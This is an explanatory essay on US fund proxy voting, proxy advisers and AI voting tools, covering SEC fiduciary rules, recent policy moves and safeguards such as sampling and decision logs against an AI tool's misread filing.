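Proxy advisers clearly influenced boards in 2011, when several fund managers voted with ISS more than 99% of the time. In Larcker and colleagues' data, pay plans that ISS opposed received 63.5% support at companies whose investors were more likely to follow ISS, and 73.5% at other companies. But an adviser that applies a client's custom policy is carrying out the client's preferences, and the client can dismiss it. Boards in effect answer to the adviser mainly when funds follow its benchmark policy without review, and to some extent when investors pick its policy from a menu.

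The designer of an AI model could affect thousands of votes by changing how the model reads a word such as "significantly". This influence alone does not make the designer a principal, because a principal also has to want something, and a model's supplier may have no view on the carmaker's pay plan or may not know that the vote is taking place. There is no good evidence yet that boards change their decisions to suit a particular model. Sadowsky advises boards not to tailor disclosures to algorithms, and to ask investors what triggers a human review and how quickly they can correct errors. The designer's role would be greater with AI representatives, because the model would have to fill in whatever an investor had not specified.

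Active shareholders, such as hedge funds and campaigners, often choose what other shareholders vote on. Couvert found that they proposed more changes where fund policies made success more likely, so an activist can take advantage of predictable fund votes without persuading any fund manager. Mirror voting would make each activist vote count for more. Today activists still depend on large fund managers in most close votes, and Morningstar reports that the ten largest support company management more than the next forty do.

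The last possibility is that the board answers only to itself. It recommends how to vote on every item and wins nearly all director elections, and standing instructions would give it votes by default. But an easy win doesn't prove that a board answers to nobody, because a company that gives in to pressure before the meeting, as Disney did, may then win by a wide margin.

The evidence suggests that on routine votes at US companies, boards answer mostly to the people who write general voting rules. These are the stewardship teams of large asset managers and, for funds that follow a benchmark automatically, the proxy advisers. In contested votes, activists and the asset managers' own judgement matter more. AI tools have not yet clearly changed this, but standing instructions and menu options that side with the board could shift power to boards if many more people enrol.

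### Informing the manager or choosing someone else

If boards answer mainly to fund managers, investors could gain influence by telling their managers what they want or by giving their votes to someone else. Fisch and Schwartz (2023), in *Corporate Democracy and the Intermediary Voting Dilemma*, prefer the first approach. They argue that managers could once assume that index fund investors shared the goal of making more money. That assumption doesn't help managers decide how to vote on a proposal for a racial equity audit, because buying an S&P 500 fund reveals nothing about an investor's view of such an audit.

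There is some evidence that fund managers don't know their investors' views. Fisch and Schwartz cite a study by Jonathon Zytnick, who found no relationship between how mutual funds voted and how their investors voted on shares they owned directly. But they also cite a Stanford survey in which investors largely chose managers who shared their views on environmental and social issues.

Fisch and Schwartz propose "informed intermediation", which would require managers to ask investors for their views, take the answers into account when voting and meeting with companies, and disclose how they did so. Managers would still decide how to vote and would not have to split their votes in proportion to the answers. This would let a manager turn vague or contradictory wishes into a decision about one company, and keep enough votes together for a board to take notice.

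Fisch and Schwartz oppose passing votes through partly because of history. Large institutions made executives listen to shareholders, and they fear that handing the votes back to millions of individuals would undo this. Vanguard's investors lend this fear some support, since the board-aligned policy became their most popular choice in 2026.

Griffin doubts that surveys would constrain managers much. Few investors will answer detailed questions, and general questions invite answers such as "maximise my wealth", which leave the manager free to vote almost any way it likes. If investors disagree, the manager must either split its votes and lose influence or vote against what some of them asked for.

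Griffin would instead let investors give their votes to almost any delegate they choose. Managers above a certain size, perhaps $100 billion in assets, would have to allow this and could exclude delegates only for reasons such as fraud or serious conflicts of interest. New advisers would then compete for investors' business rather than managers'. If an investor chose nobody, their shares would follow the choices of others in the same fund. Griffin reasons that people who buy a fund aren't necessarily endorsing how its manager votes. Griffin also prefers this default to copying the votes of the whole market, which include those of founders and hedge funds, because other investors in the fund are a better guide to what an investor who chose nobody would want.

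That default would give a small group a lot of power. With Vanguard's current enrolment and mix of policies, the owners of about 1.5% of the assets in the nurse's fund would give the carmaker's board 38% of the fund's votes at the company.

Griffin accepts that a small group of participants may not represent everyone, but argues that managers' own policies may be no more representative and that more people will take part. In a Vanguard survey Griffin cites, two thirds of investors in workplace plans said they would participate. Actual enrolment is far lower, so the argument depends on a large increase that hasn't happened. A wider choice of delegates might attract more people, but it could also change which policies participants choose.

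Griffin also suggests combining the two approaches. Investors would answer a few questions, and the manager would use the answers to assign each of them a delegate. Investors would have less to do than if they found a delegate themselves, and the manager would have less freedom than under Fisch and Schwartz's plan. The manager would still decide which delegate fits which answers, and Griffin warns that this is a particular concern when one of the options is the manager's own policy.

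## Legal duties, disclosure and other safeguards

Fisch and Schwartz would require asset managers to listen to their investors, while Griffin would let investors choose someone else to decide the votes. American law currently requires neither. It lets asset managers decide most fund votes and regulates how carefully and honestly they do so. The same general duties apply whether an analyst or a language model drafts the vote.

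### Care, loyalty and the voting rule

The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019) describes two fiduciary duties of a manager that votes a client's shares. Under the duty of care, the manager must understand the client's objectives and vote in the client's best interest. Under the duty of loyalty, it must not put its own interests ahead of the client's, and must disclose its conflicts of interest and get the client's informed consent to them.

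Under SEC rule 206(4)-6, a manager that votes for clients must carry out these duties through policies and procedures "reasonably designed" to serve the clients' best interests, and must tell clients about them, as the SEC's 2003 adopting release, *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers*, explains. Another SEC rule, 204-2, requires managers to keep voting records so that the SEC can check compliance, as Seward & Kissel's *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities* notes. Those records include any document the manager created that was material to a voting decision.

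The rule requires managers to have sound voting procedures, not to get every vote right. A manager without such procedures breaks the rule even if every vote is right. In 2009, for example, the SEC settled a case against Intech, a manager whose policies didn't explain how it would handle conflicts between its own interests and its clients'.

### Checking the facts and the proxy adviser

The 2019 guidance tells managers to investigate enough that their votes don't rest on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". It doesn't say how much is enough, but it suggests that managers using a proxy adviser could check a sample of the pre-filled votes before the platform submits them. They could also have a procedure for late information, such as the carmaker's supplement withdrawing a special award. Contested votes, and votes that the manager's policy doesn't cover, may need closer analysis.

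Managers should also consider whether one policy suits all their clients. The SEC gives the example of a growth fund and an income fund, whose investors may want different things from the same company. An AI tool that applies one policy to every fund makes these differences easy to overlook.

Managers should also consider whether the proxy adviser has adequate staff and technology, where it gets its information and how it corrects mistakes. They should review how it handles conflicts of interest, which could include finding out whether the company holding the vote has bought consulting from the adviser, and for how much. These facts can change, so managers should consider asking for updates. They must also review their own voting procedures at least once a year.

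The SEC described most of these steps as things a manager "could" do or "should consider", and wrote that its examples aren't the only way to comply. *SEC Guidance for Investment Advisers and Proxy Advisory Firms*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the approach as making the manager the "enforcer". That role is awkward for a manager that hired the proxy adviser to save work and has only one other large firm to switch to.

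The guidance covers any third party that gives substantive help with voting, which would plausibly include a company like Tumelo. A manager that builds its own tool still has the general duty to investigate, but the detailed questions about conflicts and error correction are for managers with an outside supplier. JPMorgan could therefore leave the proxy advisers and face less specific checks.

### The December 2026 supplement

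In early December 2026 the SEC added to this guidance with Release IA-7041. The SEC says a manager and a client with a passive strategy can agree that the manager won't vote, or will only vote "abstain". It counts formulaic and quantitative strategies as passive, along with index tracking. Almazora reports that the SEC also approves other arrangements in the release.

| Arrangement | What the manager does | Main drawback |
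|---|---|---|
| No voting authority | Casts no votes, even on mergers | Its shares don't help to form a quorum |
| "Abstain" only | Turns up but takes no side | Under some standards an abstention works as a vote against |
| Limited authority | Votes only on named matters, such as mergers and contested board elections, or for a set period | Nobody votes the shares on anything else |
| Mirror voting | Copies the proportions of other shareholders' votes | Also copies their mistakes and their reliance on proxy advisers |
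| Pass-through voting | Splits the vote according to fund investors' choices | Most investors don't choose |

A manager that has full voting authority can agree with the client to narrow it. But if a contract gives the manager broad discretion over investments and doesn't mention voting, the SEC treats the authority to vote as implied, and the manager has the duties that come with it.

Much of this was already allowed. In 2019 the SEC wrote that managers don't have to accept voting authority, and that a client could agree to have its shares voted as the company's management recommends. The new release applies the same principle to arrangements that have since become common. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, also pushed harder for change, saying it was "time to break with the status quo" of voting every share. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for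 Proxy Votes* (2026), he also said the aim was not to raise or lower the number of votes, and asked index fund managers to consider whether voting fits a low-cost strategy.

The release suggests that managers consider whether voting might be inconsistent with a passive client's objectives. But if a good vote raises the carmaker's value, the index and the fund rise together, so the fund tracks the index exactly as well as before. Only the cost of voting makes the fund lag. That is a reason to vote cheaply, and perhaps to skip unimportant items, but not to treat voting as inconsistent with an index fund's objectives.

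Every arrangement depends on full disclosure and the client's informed consent, which may be explicit or, in some circumstances, implied. A pension fund with a separate account negotiates the terms with its manager. In a mutual fund, the board decides, so the manager doesn't need the nurse's consent. If the board and the manager agreed to stop voting the carmaker's shares, she might find out from the fund's documents, and her remedy would be to sell her shares in the fund.

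### Conditions for AI in a staff speech

Brian Daly of the SEC gave the clearest official comments on AI voting tools in a January 2026 speech. He imagined an AI agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements and recommends votes "pretty much, for free". He said that such agents need training and that somebody needs to review their output, and that managers using them should also consider transparency, auditability and their fiduciary duties. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that Daly opposed using AI to replace human judgement, even when a model can carry out its own recommendations.

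These conditions are not binding. Daly spoke in an official capacity but not for the Commission, and the SEC says in its December release that staff statements have "no legal force or effect". A manager that ignored the conditions would break the law only if it breached its duties under the Advisers Act or rule 206(4)-6.

The conditions are also loose. Daly didn't specify who should be able to see how a tool works, or whether "review" means reading every draft or a handful a year. JPMorgan votes on roughly 100,000 proposals a year, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 17,000 hours, or more than eight people working full-time. Automated voting would then no longer be close to free, and although a firm of that size could afford the review, a small manager probably couldn't.

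Daly also set a condition for pass-through voting, that investors get enough options and clear disclosure of how each one votes. Existing menus may not meet it, since Brav and colleagues couldn't trace some of the Glass Lewis ESG policy's votes against directors to its published guidelines.

### Executive Order 14366

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14366, *Protecting American Investors From Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*. The order is aimed mainly at ISS and Glass Lewis and assigns most of the work to the SEC, according to Carlton Fields' *What Part Will the SEC Play in Proxy Adviser Drama?*.

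The order directs the SEC to consider making proxy advisers register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts. The SEC must also examine whether managers breach their duties when they follow advice based on non-financial factors, such as diversity or the environment. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Focused on Proxy Advisors*, the Federal Trade Commission is to work with the Attorney General to review state antitrust investigations of the advisers. Requiring registration would probably change less than the order suggests, because ISS is already registered.

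The most far-reaching idea concerns section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires anyone who owns more than 5% of a public company's voting shares to disclose it. Shareholders who act together as a group count as one owner. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Addressing Proxy Advisors and Shareholder Proposals* explains that the SEC must analyse whether managers can form such a group by coordinating their votes through a proxy adviser.

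Suppose five managers each own 3% of the carmaker and all follow ISS. None of them has to report individually, but if they counted as a group, they would own 15% and all five would have to report. They might never have spoken to one another and might not know which other shareholders use ISS, so they could hardly tell when the group had crossed the 5% reporting threshold.

The theory's weak point is the word "together", because a group normally requires common action and managers that buy the same advice separately may take none. The case would be stronger if managers knew of each other's reliance and used the adviser to settle on a shared position. Daly nevertheless called it a "real concern" that habitually following an adviser could pull a manager into a group. The warning may change behaviour even without a rule, since a manager can avoid the risk by adopting a custom policy. If the theory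 did succeed, it would presumably also apply to managers that follow the same AI model.

Federal agencies have since put pressure on the industry in other ways. For example, the Justice Department withdrew its 1987 letter to ISS. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) stresses that this was not an enforcement action, and that the department sees no competition problem in merely following a recommendation. That view concerns antitrust law, not section 13(d), but it fits the ordinary meaning of acting alone.

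The SEC has also proposed abolishing its rule on shareholder proposals, which the order had directed it to reconsider. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, Atkins (2026) argues that Congress never gave the agency authority to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on.

A dispute over data may matter more for proxy advisers. The SEC subpoenaed ISS for data on its clients' votes, which amounts to millions of lines according to ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026). ISS asked a federal court in Pennsylvania to block the subpoena. In late October the judge appeared reluctant to do so despite ISS's concerns about political retaliation, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*. The data could show which managers vote alike, though similar votes alone wouldn't prove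 that the managers were acting together. Neither compulsory registration nor the group theory appears to have become a rule by early December 2026.

### Courts, states and European rules

The SEC tried to regulate proxy advice more directly by treating it as "solicitation". Anyone who solicits shareholders' votes must follow federal rules on disclosure and misleading statements. The agency wrote this reading into its rules in July 2020, as Securities Law Blog's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Proxy Advisory Firms* (2026) recounts, and ISS challenged it in court. A federal judge in Washington struck down that part of the rule in 2024, and the appeals court agreed in July 2025. The courts reasoned that soliciting a vote means asking for it, which an adviser doesn't do when it answers a client's request for advice. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a seller of AI recommendations.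 The rulings leave the SEC to supervise voting advice mostly through the managers who buy it.

States have tried to fill the gap. A 2025 Texas law requires proxy advisers to disclose when their advice on Texas companies takes non-financial factors into account, and adds duties when they give clients conflicting advice on the same proposal. Those added duties would be a problem for an industry moving towards custom policies, which are meant to produce different advice for different clients. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, arguing that the law violated their right to free speech, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Austin temporarily barred the state from enforcing it against them. The order is preliminary and doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

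Other states are using existing laws. Missouri's attorney general sued ISS in November 2026 for allegedly steering investors towards environmental and social voting choices (Dickerson, 2026, *Hanaway sues ISS, claims it’s secretly pushing ESG agenda*). Like Florida's antitrust suit, the case does little about accuracy, since a politically neutral adviser can still misread a pay table.

The European Union relies on disclosure. Under its Shareholder Rights Directive, as amended in 2017, proxy advisers must publish the main features of their methods and models, their sources and their quality-control procedures. They must also report which code of conduct they follow, or explain why they follow none. Asset managers must describe their voting each year, explain their most significant votes and report their use of proxy advisers, or explain why they don't. The United Kingdom made similar requirements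 law in 2019, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees proxy advisers there. Britain's voluntary Stewardship Code, revised for 2026, has separate principles for proxy advisers.

The European rule on significant votes would give the nurse a reason for at least some decisions, which American law doesn't. But the duty to describe methods and models applies to proxy advisers and doesn't cover a manager's own AI tool, so a European manager that copied JPMorgan could disclose less about how it decides its votes.

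### What Form N-PX reveals

American funds must list their votes on Form N-PX by 31 August each year, for the 12 months to 30 June. For each item at each company, the form shows how many shares the fund voted each way and how many it had out on loan and didn't recall. Since 2024 funds have had to file it in a machine-readable format. Large institutional managers must also report their votes on executive pay.

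A vote on 20 May can take up to 103 days to become public, and a vote in early July can take almost 14 months. By then the company may have held its next annual meeting.

The form records what a fund did but not how it decided. Funds don't have to give a reason, name their proxy adviser or specify the version of the policy they used, and readers can't tell a vote that ten people debated from one that the platform submitted untouched. If a fund splits its vote, the totals don't show which menu policy produced each part. Matsusaka and Shu inferred a fund's adviser from the layout of its report, but the uniform format has probably removed that clue.

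### One misread filing, 200 funds

Suppose the manager of the nurse's fund runs 200 funds, which together own 6 million of the carmaker's shares. The manager's policy calls for a vote against the carmaker's pay plan. As in the earlier example, the manager's AI tool takes target pay from the wrong table, but this time it fills in a vote for the plan. The platform submits that vote for all 200 funds four days before the meeting.

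Shareholders cast 80 million votes, and the plan passes with 41.6 million in favor, or 52%. If the 6 million shares had been voted against it, the plan would have received 35.6 million votes, or 44.5%, and failed.

The carmaker knows its pay tables best, but it sees only the voting result, which is in its favor. Other shareholders see only the vote totals. When the funds publish their votes in August, a careful reader could compare them with the manager's policy and notice the mismatch, but might take it for a deliberate exception. Only the manager's staff are likely to catch the error in time, and nothing in the tool's output prompts them to check.

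If the tool had made the opposite mistake and voted against a plan that met the policy, the carmaker might have heard of it and telephoned. Companies have a strong incentive to correct only the errors that hurt them. A manager that relies on complaints to find its tool's mistakes will therefore correct only wrong votes against management, and its voting will gradually shift in management's favour.

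| Safeguard | Who might notice the error | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling pre-filled votes | Manager's staff, if they pick this vote and open the filing | Before the meeting |
| Procedure for late information | Nobody, because the original filing was correct | Does not apply |
| Annual review | Manager's compliance staff | Up to a year later |
| Checks on a proxy adviser | Nobody, if the manager built the tool | Does not apply |
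| Form N-PX | Anyone who compares the votes with the policy and the filing | Up to 103 days after the meeting |
| European-style explanation of significant votes | Manager's staff, when they have to write the reason | After the meeting |
| IA-7041 arrangements | Nobody, though a fund that mirrored or abstained wouldn't have used the tool | Does not apply |

Until voting closes, the manager can correct a mistaken vote by sending new instructions. Afterwards it can't change the result, but since the pay vote is advisory, it can write to the board to say how it meant to vote. An honest board would then treat the pay plan as one that most votes should have opposed. After a merger vote, the deal would go ahead despite such a letter.

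An automated voting mistake that involved no AI led the investment firm T. Rowe Price to pay its clients about $194 million. In 2013 the firm publicly opposed the buyout of the computer maker Dell, and its staff entered votes against the deal. When the meeting was rescheduled, the ISS voting system restored T. Rowe's default, which was to support management on mergers, and voted about 30 million shares for the buyout. In 2016 a Delaware court held that T. Rowe's clients had lost the right to seek a higher price for those shares, because Delaware gives that right only to holders who didn't vote for the deal.

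T. Rowe compensated clients for a measurable loss. In the carmaker example, the loss from a pay plan that shareholders failed to reject is nearly impossible to calculate. The manager is still the first to be blamed. Atkins said in December 2026, according to EconoTimes, that managers remain responsible for their votes when they use proxy advisers. The same logic should apply when they use software. In its new release, the SEC also cites for comparison a 1951 case in which the Supreme Court held a bankruptcy trustee liable for known breaches by the trustee's agents.

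Whether the manager broke rule 206(4)-6 would depend on its procedures. If it tested the tool, sampled its drafts and missed this one, it would have a good defence. If nobody ever checked, the size of the error, repeated across 200 funds, would count heavily against it. The SEC could bring a case without showing that the manager meant harm. The Advisers Act doesn't let investors like the nurse sue for damages. The fund might have a claim under its contract or state law, but its board would have to decide that recovering an uncertain loss was worth suing its own manager. The supplier of the language model would owe whatever its contract with the manager provides, which may be very little.

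### Possible remedies and their costs

Sampling is the improvement that requires the least work, and managers could do it now. The average fund voted on 1,504 proposals at US companies in the 2017 season, according to figures the SEC cites. At that rate, 200 funds would cast about 300,000 votes a year. Checking a random 1% of them against the filings, at ten minutes each, would take at most 500 hours a year, and less in practice because many funds vote on the same items.

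Because of that repetition, sampling by vote concentrates the checking on widely held companies, where one mistake affects the most shares. If all 200 funds vote on the carmaker's pay plan, the chance that a 1% sample includes at least one of those votes is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the manager instead removed the duplicates and sampled 1% of decisions, the chance of checking the pay plan would be 1%. Sampling works only if staff check the sample before the platform submits the votes, and if they read the filing rather than the tool's summary of it.

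Decision logs, which record how the tool and the staff reached each vote, would help find errors that sampling misses. They should include the passages the tool used and the model's version. The carmaker's log would show that the figure came from the wrong table, and the manager could then search for every other vote that used the same table. Storage costs little, and rule 204-2 may already require some of these records, depending on which documents were material to the decision.

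The greater drawback is that a plaintiff or hostile official could use the same logs as an auditor. ISS's fight over its subpoena shows how much some investors fear giving voting data to the government. Publishing every log would also let companies study how the tool interprets filings and write theirs to suit it. A reasonable compromise would be to give full logs to the fund's board and an independent auditor, and to publish only error rates and the share of votes that a person reviewed.

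Override records, which count how often staff change the tool's drafts, are easy to keep but hard to interpret. An override rate of zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is reading the drafts. A manager can find out which by inserting drafts it knows are wrong. If staff catch only 12 out of 20, they would probably miss many real errors too. The test takes staff time in the busiest months, and the manager must remove the false drafts before the platform submits them.

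Publishing the voting rules costs almost nothing, and most large managers already do it. For AI voting, the rules would also have to define vague terms such as "significantly". Precise rules let investors check votes, but they also make it easier for boards to comply only on paper. Publishing the rule would not have prevented the carmaker error, because the tool had the right rule but used the wrong number when applying it.

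A regulator could cap the proportion of a company's votes that depend on one model. This would limit how many votes a single error could affect, a risk that no single manager can see. To enforce the cap, the regulator would have to know which model every manager uses at every meeting, and small managers might lose access to the best model because larger ones had already used up the cap. The cap might also fail to prevent shared errors, because models from different suppliers can misread the same confusing table.

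A better option for most managers would be to add a second model from another supplier and have staff review the votes on which the two disagree. Suppose a manager votes on 30,000 proposals and each model misreads 1% of them. One model would produce 300 errors. If the two models' errors were independent, the models would disagree on about 594 proposals and both be wrong on only about 3. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 100 hours. In practice the errors would overlap more, so the reviews would catch fewer of them, but the manager could measure the overlap on past filings before paying for the second model.

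Managers could also send companies the facts that the tool has extracted, without the recommendation, and ask for corrections. If the carmaker had to confirm its chief executive's target pay in writing, it would have less chance to stay silent about an error that helped it. Managers with shares in thousands of companies would need to automate the exchange, and companies would face requests from many managers at once. If companies published a standard file of key pay figures with each proxy statement, both sides would avoid most of that work, and the AI tool would have fewer tables to interpret and so fewer chances to make mistakes.
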